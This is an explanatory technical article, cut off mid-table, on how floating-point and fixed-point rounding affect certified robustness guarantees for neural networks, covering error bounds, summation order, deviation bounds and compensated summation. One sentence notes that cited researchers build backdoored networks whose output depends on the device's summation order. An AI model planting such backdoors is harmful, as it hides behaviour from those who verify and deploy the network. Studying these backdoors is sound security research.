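# Certified neural-network inference with robust arithmetic: achievable guarantees and their cost

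## What is guaranteed, and how computers round

A trained neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and combines them with weights fixed during training to compute one score per class. A classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Most proofs about networks concern this function computed with real numbers, without rounding. The device that runs the network stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. Its scores are usually very close to the function's but rarely identical, so a proof about the function does not automatically apply to the device.

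Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) formalise this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They write f(x; θ) for the real-arithmetic network with input x and weights θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the deployed network as computed by a particular device and its software. E is everything in the environment that can affect the result, including number format, hardware, software optimisations and the order of operations. The function r is defined only for inputs the device can represent, and its value is a set of possible outputs when the environment behaves randomly. The deviation is the difference between r and f. Research on certified inference with robust arithmetic tries to bound the deviation, make it repeatable, or prove something about r directly.

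The word "certified" means different things in aviation and in research on network verification. In aviation, it means that a safety authority has approved a product. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense. A manufacturer tests, analyses and documents its equipment until it satisfies the European Union Aviation Safety Agency or the US Federal Aviation Administration. In network verification, a certificate is a mathematical proof about a network's answers and does not require an authority's approval. Cryptographic proofs of inference certify which computation a provider ran, not that its answer is robust. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) tests a sampling-based protocol of this kind on the image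 network ResNet-18.

### A layer is mostly dot products

A network computes its scores layer by layer. A layer takes the vector z that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes each entry through an activation function φ:

output = φ(Wz + b)

Each entry of Wz is a dot product, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ, and nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of these. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies several networks, including a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The classifier's first layer has 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, so it requires about 1.6 million multiplications per image. The device keeps the running total of each dot product in a register called the accumulator. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers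 with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it adds no rounding error, though smooth activations such as the sigmoid do.

### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point arithmetic represents numbers in base-two scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant bits multiplied by a power of two. The IEEE 754 standard defines the common formats. Computers round results that need more digits than the format holds. In decimal with three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

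| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 | 2^-14 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 | 2^-126 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 | 2^-1022 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. It is about one part in 17 million in float32 and one part in 2,048 in float16.

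These values assume the default rounding mode, which returns the nearest representable number and breaks ties by choosing the neighbour whose last bit is zero ("ties to even"). Another mode also rounds to nearest but breaks ties away from zero. The remaining three modes round towards zero (by cutting off the extra bits), upwards or downwards, and their relative error can reach 2u. Rounding upwards and downwards is still useful because a program can compute a lower estimate with every operation rounded down and an upper estimate with every operation rounded up, and the exact value lies between them.

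Relative error bounds fail at both ends of the range. Below the smallest normal number lie the subnormal numbers, which are evenly spaced and have fewer and fewer significant bits as they approach zero. There a product can lose most of its relative accuracy, although the absolute error stays minute. Murray therefore uses an error model with two terms. For a basic operation ∘ on numbers x and y, the computed result is

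fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η

where δ is at most u in size and η is at most half the smallest subnormal number (2^-150 in float32). For addition and subtraction η is zero, since an exact sum that lands in the subnormal range is always representable.

Some software replaces subnormal numbers with zero for speed. Murray tested TensorFlow and found that it did this in both float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn it off. With this replacement, the term η grows to the size of the smallest normal number and also applies to additions. An error of about 10^-38 hardly matters in practice, but a proof that assumed standard behaviour would not apply to such software.

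A result too large for the format overflows to infinity, and the formula above no longer holds. Any error bound based on that formula therefore needs a separate argument that no overflow occurs. This argument is usually easy in float32, but the largest finite float16 value is 65,504, which a long dot product can exceed.

### Fixed-point numbers

Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers to represent multiples of a fixed fraction, 2^-f, where f is the number of fractional bits. To convert a real number x, the device computes x · 2^f and rounds the result to an integer. With f = 8, 0.1 becomes 26, which represents 26/256, or about 0.1016.

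Addition is plain integer addition and makes no rounding error. The product of two such integers has 2f fractional bits, so the device shifts it right by f bits and rounds. Squaring the 0.1 of the example gives 26 × 26 = 676, which the shift and rounding turn into 3. This stands for about 0.0117, while the right answer is 0.01, so the relative error is 17%. The absolute error is small and has a fixed limit, but the relative error of a small number can be large. With floating-point numbers, the relative error has a fixed limit, but the absolute error of a large number can be large.

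In exchange, Geyer and colleagues point out, the order of the operations stops mattering. Integer sums come out the same in any order, provided that the accumulator is wide enough for the total. (If the hardware clamps a total that grows too large to the largest value it can hold, order matters again.)

### Why the order of a sum matters

The float32 sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 depends on the order of addition. The exact sum is 1. Adding from left to right starts with 2^24 + 1 = 16,777,217, which takes 25 significant bits, one more than float32 has. This number is halfway between the adjacent float32 values 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so float32 rounds it to 16,777,216 under the ties-to-even rule. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. If the device computes 2^24 − 2^24 first and then adds 1, it gets the correct sum of 1.

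Both executions obey IEEE 754. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect of precision with the left-to-right sum, which float64 evaluates to 1, and the effect of order with a similar sum built on 2^53. If a neuron had these numbers as its weights and constant inputs of 1, its output would depend on the device. The researchers build backdoored networks around such neurons.

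The example is extreme, but ordinary sums have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines on why language models give varying answers, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers over 10,000 random shuffles. The exact total is zero, and the largest computed total was about 8 × 10^-17.

A model's author rarely chooses the summation order. Graphics processors (GPUs) have many cores, and adding a hundred numbers one after another leaves nearly all the cores idle. A faster program might split the sum into five groups of twenty, add the groups in parallel, and then combine the five totals. This brackets the sum differently from left-to-right addition, but in the same way on every run. With "atomic" additions, the order can vary between runs, because each core adds its partial result to a shared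 total as soon as it finishes.

The evidence suggests that this race between cores, though often blamed, is not why outputs vary in most current software. Thinking Machines repeated one GPU matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical bits each time. The result did change with the batch size, the number of inputs that the device processes together, because the library splits its sums differently for differently shaped matrices. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reached much the same conclusion with two common programs for running language models. Outputs were identical bit for bit once he fixed the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size. The only real source of randomness he found was atomic addition, in certain routines for models with integer weights. Other inputs in a batch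 affected a result only through their number, not their content.

These experiments used language models, but the same mechanism affects image networks. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes how the summation order in convolutions, which are sliding dot products, depends on the width of the processor's vector unit and on the routine that the software selects at run time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes in its literature review that deep-learning frameworks may also choose algorithms by automatic tuning, which is another source of variation.

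Changing the hardware can add further variation, because two GPU generations need not select the same routine, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Tensor cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips, also differ between generations. They add several products at once and cut off low-order bits where the standard would round to nearest, so neither the error model for individually rounded operations nor proofs that rely on it apply directly to them.

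### What a robustness certificate proves

Suppose a network assigns class i to an input x. A robustness certificate is a proof that no input within a distance ε of x gets a different class, and ε is the certified radius. Certified radii from different papers often can't be compared directly, because the papers may measure distance differently. Murray uses Euclidean length, while other tools limit the change to each pixel separately. To compare the two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, Murray converts a Euclidean radius of 0.3 into a per-pixel limit of 0.0107, the largest that keeps every permitted change inside the Euclidean ball.

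The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. A certificate is a proof that every margin stays positive at every input within ε.

A certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and a verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither property is of much use alone. A program that certifies nothing is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for adversarial examples (inputs altered to change the class) on the deployed network is complete if the network is declared robust whenever the search finds none. The search will find none if none exist, but it is not sound, because it may miss one that does. Soundness also depends on which computation is being certified, since a certifier can be sound for the real-arithmetic network and unsound for the deployed execution of the same network. Success is usually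 measured by verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also receive a certificate.

Two further quantities turn this into something a computer can check quickly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector, by Euclidean length; a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other has spectral norm 3. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, multiplying the spectral norms of a ReLU network's layers gives a valid, if often generous, Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If L is such a constant for the margin, x is robust whenever

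margin at x > L · ε

With a margin of 2.0, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the certificate holds.

Certifiers fall into a few families:

- Interval bounds carry a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, and refined versions carry linear expressions in place of plain ranges.
- Lipschitz bounds limit how fast the margin can fall and compare that with the margin at x, as above.
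- Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, takes a majority vote, and derives a radius for the voting classifier that holds with high probability.
- Exact solvers translate the network and the robustness question into a logic or optimisation problem and search for a proof or a counterexample, which can take exponential time.

### Four guarantees and how they relate

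A claim that a network's arithmetic is trustworthy can refer to any of four different things:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same bits on every run.
- A deviation bound: the deployed scores lie within a known distance of the real-arithmetic ones.
- A real-arithmetic certificate: the network as a mathematical function is robust at x.
- A deployed certificate: what the device computes is robust at x.

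Repeatability implies none of the other guarantees. A device that adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24 from left to right returns 0 on every run, although the correct sum is 1. Repeatability can also be partial, since a program may give the same bits on repeated runs but not at another batch size or on another chip. *CertiSum* (2026) distinguishes adding in a repeatable order, which is enough for identical runs, from accumulating the sum exactly and rounding once at the end, which gives the same result in any order. Repeatability does make auditing possible. Cankaya notes that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its input, require deterministic arithmetic.

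A deviation bound does not imply repeatability, because two runs can differ and both lie within the bound. It does not imply robustness either, because the deployed scores may agree with the real-arithmetic scores to six digits at an input where a small change would switch the real-arithmetic network's predicted class.

The two kinds of certificate do not imply each other. If the smallest real-arithmetic margin within ε of x is positive but only 10^-9, and rounding shifts the scores by 10^-7, the real-arithmetic certificate is correct, but the device may still classify some nearby input differently. Murray found inputs where this happens even for a certifier with formally verified code. Conversely, the device may keep the original class where the real-arithmetic network changes its answer. Szász and colleagues point out that rounding can turn a slightly negative margin into zero, and the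 device's tie-breaking rule may then choose the original class. The real-arithmetic network may also change class only at points between representable inputs, which the device never receives.

However, a real-arithmetic argument that leaves some slack can be combined with a deviation bound. Suppose every deployed score is within d of its real-arithmetic value, at x and at every representable input within ε of x. Each margin involves two scores, so it can be off by up to 2d. In the example above, suppose now that 2.0 is the margin the device reports at x. The real margin at x is then at least 2.0 − 2d. It can fall by at most 1.5 within a distance of 0.3, and the deployed margin at the new input can be another 2d lower. The deployed margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 4d, so the deployed certificate holds if d is below 0.125.

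The Lipschitz step has to take place in real arithmetic because the deployed execution has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount, however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier uses a sharper version of the same argument. Its check is stricter than the real-arithmetic check, so every input that passes also has a real-arithmetic certificate. This does not hold for deployed certificates in general.

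A certificate for a deployed network is reliable only if its assumptions about the device's arithmetic are correct. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the device's output if the certifier follows the device's summation order, precision and rounding. They also prove that when the order is unknown, the bounds miss a possible result for some sums. Repeatability helps because it leaves only one order to analyse, but it is not necessary. The dot-product error bound that Murray uses holds for every summation order, as long as each operation rounds in the standard way.

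## Bounding the rounding error of a whole network

A bound on a network's deviation starts from a single rounded operation. In the error model above, rounding multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. The model's other term, η, matters only for products very close to zero, so the derivation below omits it until the end.

### One dot product

Take a dot product of three terms, added from left to right. The device rounds three products and two additions, so it computes

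((w₁z₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂z₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₄) + w₃z₃(1 + δ₃))(1 + δ₅)

Multiplying this out gives the original three products, each with its own error factor. For w₁z₁ the factor is (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₄)(1 + δ₅), and for w₃z₃ it is (1 + δ₃)(1 + δ₅). In a dot product of n terms, every product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so its factor has at most n parts, each between 1 − u and 1 + u. The whole factor therefore differs from 1 by at most

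γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

which is roughly n · u while n · u is small. Adding up the terms gives

|fl(w · z) − w · z| ≤ γ_n · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

The term η adds almost nothing: about 2 × 10^-42 for 3,072 terms in float32.

This bound holds for every summation order. Another order changes which additions a product goes through, but no order can put it through more than n − 1 of them. Two devices that add the same products in different orders can therefore differ by at most twice the bound. (The proof that Murray checked by computer, with the proof assistant Rocq, covers only left-to-right addition. The extension to other orders rests on the textbook argument.)

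For the 3,072 inputs of the CIFAR-10 classifier's first layer, γ_n is about 1.8 × 10^-4 in float32 and 3.4 × 10^-13 in float64. If the absolute values of the products add up to 20, the float32 result is within 0.0037 of the exact one. In float16, n · u is 1.5 and γ_n is about 3.5. The bound still holds, but it is useless because it allows an error large enough to flip the sign of the result. Textbooks often replace γ_n with the slightly larger n · u/(1 − n · u), which is valid only when n · u is below 1. Murray's exact form has no such limit, but the certifier rejects any network with a layer where n · u reaches 1, including this classifier in float16.

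The bound is proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. For the sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 from the previous section, the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, and the float32 bound is about 6. Summing from left to right gives an actual error of 1, which is as large as the correct answer. A bound of this form cannot guarantee a small relative error when large terms cancel.

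### Ruling out overflow

Murray's separate check for overflow uses the same sum of absolute values. Every partial sum, in any order, is at most that sum times 1 + γ_n in magnitude, apart from the tiny underflow term. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum itself by the Euclidean norm of the row of weights times the Euclidean norm of the layer's input vector. If this bound, multiplied by 1 + γ_n and with the largest bias added, stays below the format's largest finite number, the layer cannot overflow. Murray also checks the largest single product of a weight and an input.

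Each layer after the first receives the vector the device computed, including its rounding errors, so its overflow check depends on the previous layer's deviation bound. Each deviation bound, in turn, assumes that its own layer has passed the overflow check. The proof therefore establishes both properties together, layer by layer. This is not circular, because the first layer's input is exact.

### Carrying the error through the layers

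For a robustness certificate, the bound has to hold at every representable input within ε of x, since the attacker chooses the input. Murray's method needs two numbers per layer. The radius r_l is an upper limit on the length of the real-arithmetic network's output from layer l, and D_l is an upper limit on the length of the deviation there. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of a matrix and ‖b‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector. For a ReLU network, the radii start from r_0 = ‖x‖ + ε and grow by

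r_l = ‖W_l‖ · r_(l−1) + ‖b_l‖

The deviation starts from D_0 = 0 and grows by

D_l = α_l · D_(l−1) + β_l

To see where α and β come from, write the device's input to the layer as z + d, where z is the real-arithmetic value and d is the deviation so far. By the dot-product bound, the device multiplies this vector by W + ΔW instead of W, where each entry of ΔW is at most γ_n times the size of the corresponding weight. Subtracting the correct product Wz leaves W·d + ΔW·z + ΔW·d. The first part is the old deviation, stretched by the layer. The second is new rounding error, and the third is rounding error on the old deviation. Adding the bias rounds the result once more, which raises γ_n to γ_(n+1). This gives

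α_l = ‖W_l‖ + γ_(n+1) · ‖ |W_l| ‖

β_l = γ_(n+1) · ‖ |W_l| ‖ · r_(l−1) + u · ‖b_l‖ + a tiny term for underflow

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bound uses |W| because the signs of the rounding errors are unknown, and in the worst case they all add up in the same direction. The norm of |W| can be much larger than that of W. For example, a 512-by-512 matrix with entries 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows has spectral norm 22.6, while its |W| has norm 512. In float32, γ is so small that this hardly affects α, which is close to the spectral norm of W. In β, the norm of |W| determines the size of the new error.

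The recursion also works for other activation functions that map zero to zero and add no rounding error of their own, with α and β multiplied by the function's Lipschitz constant. The sigmoid and tanh need an extra term that Murray's theory does not include.

### A three-layer example

Consider a network with three layers, each with the weight matrix

W = [0.75, 1; 1, −0.75]

and the bias (0.5, 0). The first two layers apply ReLU and the last applies nothing. The norm of W is 1.25 and the norm of |W| is 1.75. The network runs in float16, where n = 2 gives γ_3 ≈ 0.001466. Then α is 1.25 + 1.75 × 0.001466 ≈ 1.2526, and β is 0.002565 times the incoming radius, plus 0.000244 for the bias. For all inputs of length at most 1, the recursion gives:

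| Layer | Incoming radius | Inherited error α · D | New error β | Total D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.0035 | 0.0047 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 2.6875 | 0.0103 | 0.0071 | 0.0175 |

No value in the last layer can exceed 3.9, so overflow is out of the question.

With the float16 numbers nearest to 0.8 and 0.6 as input, the network returns about (3.53117, 1.04646) in real arithmetic. Rounding every operation to float16 by hand gives (3.53125, 1.04688). The deviation has length 0.0004, about a fortieth of the bound. Some of the gap between the deviation and the bound comes from operations that happened to be exact, such as multiplying by 1. The rest comes from errors that partly cancelled, which cannot be assumed in a worst-case bound. In float32, the same recursion gives a bound of about 2 × 10^-6.

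For a certificate, Murray treats the last layer separately and bounds the error in each margin instead of the error in the whole output.

### Backward error

The output computed with rounding is also the exact output of a network with slightly different weights, as Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights and input for which the exact output equals the computed one. To first order, the relative error of the output is at most the backward error times the network's condition number, which measures how sensitive the output is to small relative changes in the weights and input.

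Their theorem allows each weight in a layer with n inputs to change by a relative amount of about (n + ℓ/κ) · u. Here ℓ · u bounds the relative error in computing the activation function, and κ is the activation's condition number at the point of evaluation. For a layer with 784 inputs in float32, the dot product contributes about 4.7 × 10^-5. Storing the weights in float16 can change each one by ten times as much, so someone who accepts float16 weights has little reason to worry about float32 arithmetic in that layer.

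The term ℓ/κ can be large where the activation function is nearly flat. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2 in their software. At an input of 5, κ is about 0.0009 and ℓ/κ is about 2,200, more than the contribution of a dot product with 784 terms. They conclude that activation functions should be computed in higher precision in such regions. However, the computed tanh value is accurate to a relative error of 2u there. The backward error is large because it takes a big change in the input to produce even a tiny change in the output.

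The altered weights depend on the input, so a certifier still needs a bound over the whole set of inputs and cannot just certify one slightly altered network in place of the original.

### If rounding errors behave randomly

The factor n in these bounds comes from assuming that all n errors have the same sign. If their signs are instead random and independent, the errors mostly cancel, and their total grows like √n. Beuzeville and colleagues assume that each rounding error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. This lets them replace n with λ√n, giving a bound that holds for a given weight with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2). A larger λ raises this probability but loosens the bound.

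| Assumptions | Largest relative change to a weight (leading term) |
|---|---|
| Standard error model only | (n + ℓ/κ) · u |
| Dot-product errors have mean zero, as above | (λ√n + ℓ/κ) · u |
| Activation errors do too | λ√(n + ℓ²/κ²) · u |
| Dot-product errors as above, and weights are independent with mean zero | (c + ℓ/κ) · u, with c about 2.5 |

The improvement is smaller than a factor of √n because the bound must hold for all weights at once. One of the test networks has layers of 784 × 500, 500 × 500 (twice) and 500 × 10 weights, about 897,000 in total. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires a λ of about 6.2. For the 784-input layer, λ√n is then about 173, which improves on the worst case by a factor of 4.5 instead of 28. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ = 1 in their experiments, which makes the lower bound on the probability negative. Their probabilistic curves therefore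 predict typical errors without guaranteeing a bound.

The gain is most useful in low precision. For a float16 layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons, the same calculation at 1% gives about 0.19 instead of the useless γ_n of 3.5.

Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with the nearer value more likely, satisfies the assumption, but ordinary rounding to nearest does not always. Suppose a float32 accumulator holds 2^24 and the device adds 1 to it a thousand times. With rounding to nearest, each addition rounds back to 2^24, so the final error is 1,000. With stochastic rounding, each addition gives an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the total error averages zero and is typically around 32, roughly the square root of 1,000.

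The last row of the table has no dependence on n, but its assumptions are harder to defend. Beuzeville and colleagues point out that the weights of trained networks such as ResNet-50 often look like draws from a normal distribution around zero. That does not show they are independent, and training adjusts them jointly. The estimate of 2.5 for c also assumes that all weights lie within two standard deviations of zero, but about 5% of normally distributed values fall outside that range.

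The measurements nevertheless fit the theory quite well. Beuzeville and colleagues computed networks in float32 with simple loops and used float64 as the reference. They approximated the backward error because they could not compute it exactly. For a one-layer network with random positive weights and inputs, the square-root bound followed the error almost exactly. With values centred on zero, it was too pessimistic, and the bound without n fitted better. The square-root bound was also too pessimistic, and the bound without n a better fit, for two networks trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The convolutional network had about a tenth of the fully connected network's backward error but a similar output error, so its condition number was about ten times larger.

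These results help an engineer choose a number format, but they are much weaker support for a robustness certificate because their probability applies to one execution at one input. A certificate covers every representable input within ε, and under rounding to nearest an attacker may search for an input where the rounding errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Different precision for different neurons

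Bounds on the length of a whole vector hide large differences between neurons, so *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) bounds each neuron's relative error separately. To first order, the bound is found by adding the neuron's own accumulation error to the largest relative error from the previous layer, multiplying that sum by two condition numbers, and then adding the activation's rounding error. The condition numbers are that of the activation function and that of the dot product, which is the sum of the products' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the products' sum.

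A neuron that adds 5 and 4.9 has a dot-product condition number of 1, while one that adds 5 and −4.9 has a condition number of 99 and loses about two more decimal digits of accuracy. If a neuron's sum is negative by more than its rounding error bound, ReLU turns it into zero, and its rounding error disappears.

El arar and colleagues use this to save computation. Their algorithm computes a whole layer with a low-precision accumulator, estimates each neuron's condition number from the result, and recomputes only the neurons above a chosen threshold in higher precision. They tested it on fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. In many cases it was clearly more accurate than using low precision throughout, and it used far fewer computing resources than high precision throughout. The error analysis is rigorous, but the algorithm relies on quick estimates of the condition numbers,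 so it does not guarantee an error bound for a given input.

Much matrix hardware can take low-precision inputs and accumulate in high precision, a simpler option that El arar and colleagues describe as losing little or no speed. Two float16 numbers have 11 significant bits each, so their product has at most 22 and fits exactly into float32. Only the additions round, with the float32 unit roundoff. For 3,072 terms, the error is at most about 1.8 × 10^-4 of the sum of the products' absolute values, compared with a factor n · u of 1.5 for float16 accumulation. Storing the result in float16 adds a relative error of at most 4.9 × 10^-4.

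This calculation assumes that every addition rounds to nearest. Tensor cores do not round this way, so they need their own error model. Murray leaves their accumulators to future work, although float16 networks usually run on tensor cores.

### Letting a program track the errors

A program can also carry an error bound along with every number in the network. Lauter and Volkova (2020), in *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis*, replace each number with a record that holds an interval of possible values and bounds on the absolute and relative errors. Interval arithmetic updates the range of values, and a form of affine arithmetic updates the error bounds. Both bounds are necessary. Absolute errors add up in a sum, while a relative bound can become infinite if the terms cancel. Relative errors are easier to handle in multiplication and division.

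The main weakness of the method is that it does not track how numbers are related. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, although the result is always 0. Lauter and Volkova call this the decorrelation effect. They give every number an identifier so that the program can detect when it subtracts two copies of the same value, but this does not help with quantities related in less obvious ways.

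Classifiers can tolerate low precision because of how softmax handles errors. Many networks end with this function, which turns scores into probabilities. An absolute error in the scores becomes a relative error in the probabilities that is at most 5.5 times as large, regardless of the number of classes. If the top class has a probability of at least 60%, a relative error of up to 9% in each probability cannot change the answer, so the scores can be off by about 0.0165.

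For MobileNet, an image network with 28 convolutional layers, the program bounded the relative error of the probabilities by 11.5 times 2^(1−k), where k is the number of significant bits. With k = 8 this is 8.98%, below the 9.09% that the 60% rule allows. The guarantee does not cover images on which the network is less confident, and Lauter and Volkova leave it to other tools to establish that confidence. They ran the analysis on one representative input per class, which took 4.2 hours per class on a laptop. At that rate, MobileNet's 1,000 classes would take 175 days.

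### Where depth defeats the bound

Geyer and colleagues, by contrast, judged affine arithmetic impossible to use on deep networks, although it works on small ones. They used it to carry the error of converting a real number to fixed point, at most 2^-f, through a pretrained ResNet-18 at several bit widths, and compared the computed bounds with the errors they measured. The bounds grew with the number of layers, so they dropped the method and chose their bit widths by testing.

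Their result does not directly contradict the MobileNet figures, because the networks, number formats and error measures all differ. It agrees with what the layer recursion predicts. In the recursion, an error in the first of 18 layers is multiplied by α seventeen times, so it grows by a factor of 44 if α is 1.25, as in the small example, and by a factor of 129 million if α is 3. The actual error grows far less, because it rarely points in the direction that a layer stretches most and errors of opposite sign cancel.

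The recursion can still work on networks with small spectral norms. Murray's image classifiers have eight to twelve hidden layers, but they are trained in a way that favours a small Lipschitz constant. Ordinary pretrained networks are not, and more precision only partly helps. Going from float32 to float64 shrinks the bound by a factor of about 500 million, but embedded hardware can rarely spare the extra time and memory.

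### Sampling the error instead

When a bound is too loose to use, engineers can estimate the typical error by running the network repeatedly with random rounding, typically ten times or more, and looking at the spread of the outputs. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the PyTorch framework that does this. It offers stochastic rounding and a faster mode that moves each rounded result up or down by one unit in its last place, with equal probability. Verrou, an earlier tool, makes deep-learning models run 10 to 1,000 times slower. Fuzzy PyTorch was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou on three networks, for digits, brain scans and speech, and it ran on models of up to 341 million parameters.

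Sampling remains useful for deep networks because the samples reflect cancellation between errors. But their spread only estimates the error for the inputs tested, and it can miss an error that the normal execution makes every time. In the example of adding 1 to 2^24 a thousand times, stochastic rounding gives a spread of about 32, while the ordinary float32 result is wrong by 1,000. Comparing the average of the samples with the ordinary result would reveal the problem. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues found a similar pattern when summing the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in float32. The average under stochastic rounding stayed close to the float64 value, whereas the up-or-down mode drifted towards the ordinary float32 result.

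The samples also come from a slightly different program than the deployed one. To insert the random rounding, Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues replaced Intel's matrix library with an open-source one, which may add numbers in a different order. They left the exponential and logarithm functions unperturbed because random rounding produced large errors in them. They also left the final step, which picks the highest score, unperturbed because the up-or-down mode could change the winner when two scores were close.

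## Making floating-point sums accurate and repeatable

The bounds in the previous section are for a given summation method. Changing the method can reduce the error or make the result the same on every run, but achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a device that sums with high accuracy, but in whatever order its cores finish, may return totals that are all very close to the true sum yet differ in the last bit.

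### Naive, pairwise and compensated sums

Naive summation adds the terms one after another. It takes n − 1 additions, and its error is at most γ_(n−1) · S, where S = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|.

Pairwise summation adds neighbouring terms, then adds those totals in pairs, and continues until one number remains. It also takes n − 1 additions, but each term goes through only about log₂ n of them. For 3,072 terms, that is 12 additions instead of up to 3,071, and the error bound shrinks accordingly.

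Kahan summation, which William Kahan published in 1965, keeps a correction c alongside the running total s. Both s and c start at zero, and each new term x takes four operations:

1. y = x − c
2. t = s + y
3. c = (t − s) − y, which is two operations
4. s = t, which is only a copy

In step 3, t − s is the amount by which the total actually grew and y is the amount by which it should have grown. Their difference is the rounding error of step 2, and the algorithm subtracts it from the next term. The float32 sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24, for which naive summation returns 0, now comes out right:

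| Term x | y | New total s | New correction c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 | 2^24 | 2^24 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2^24 | −1 |
| −2^24 | −2^24 + 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the total should have grown by 1 but stayed the same, so c becomes −1. In the third row, y is −16,777,215, which float32 can represent without rounding, and the total is exactly 1.

To first order, the remaining rounding errors are those in y, those in t − s, and that of the last addition. They total at most 3u · S, regardless of the number of terms, provided n · u is small. Textbooks usually state 2u · S, which is correct if the running total is always at least as large as the next term, because t − s is then exact. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) derives a first-order bound for the algorithm and notes a discrepancy with earlier bounds.

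Kahan's method can still fail when a large term follows a small one. For 1, 2^25 and −2^25, the difference t − s in the second step should be 2^25 − 1, which needs 25 bits. It rounds to 2^25, the correction becomes 0, and the final answer is 0 instead of 1. Arnold Neumaier's 1974 variant returns 1 for this sum. It checks which of the two numbers being added is larger, recovers the error from the smaller one, and collects the errors in a separate total that it adds only at the end.

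### Error-free transformations

The algorithm TwoSum finds the rounding error of an addition without comparing the two numbers. For inputs a and b it computes, with ordinary rounding at each operation,

s = a + b

z = s − a

e = (a − (s − z)) + (b − z)

Here z is roughly the part of b included in s, and s − z is the part of a included in s. The last line adds up what is missing from each. The sum s + e equals a + b exactly. The program is three lines long, but its proof needs a lengthy case analysis, as *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (2025) notes. Ole Møller discovered the algorithm and Donald Knuth proved it correct.

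*Lord of the Precision, the Two Floats* (2026) counts six operations for TwoSum and three for FastTwoSum, a shortcut for the case |a| ≥ |b|. TwoProduct does the same for a multiplication, returning the rounded product p and the exact error ab − p, as long as nothing underflows. Dekker's version splits each factor into two parts and takes 17 operations. Most current processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes ab + c with a single rounding and so gives the error of a product in one extra instruction. The error of a sum still takes five extra instructions, and *Wanted* (2016) proposes a hardware instruction to close that gap.

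The Ogita–Rump–Oishi dot product (2005) combines the two transformations. It applies TwoProduct to the first pair of numbers, which gives a running total s and an error total c. For each further pair w and z it then does the following:

1. TwoProduct(w, z) gives p and the error e₁.
2. TwoSum(s, p) gives the new s and the error e₂.
3. The errors join the error total: c = c + (e₁ + e₂).

At the end it returns s + c. The exact dot product equals s plus all the individual errors, so new rounding arises only in adding up the errors and in the final addition. The errors come to at most about γ_n · S in total, where S is now the sum of the products' absolute values. Adding them naively loses at most a fraction γ_n of that. The whole error is therefore at most about

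u · |w · z| + γ_n² · S

which is what one would get by computing in twice the precision and rounding once.

The last column of the table gives the float32 error bound for 3,072 terms whose absolute values add up to 20. The bounds in the first four rows cover only the summation, not the rounding of any products.

| Method | Operations | Error bound | Example |
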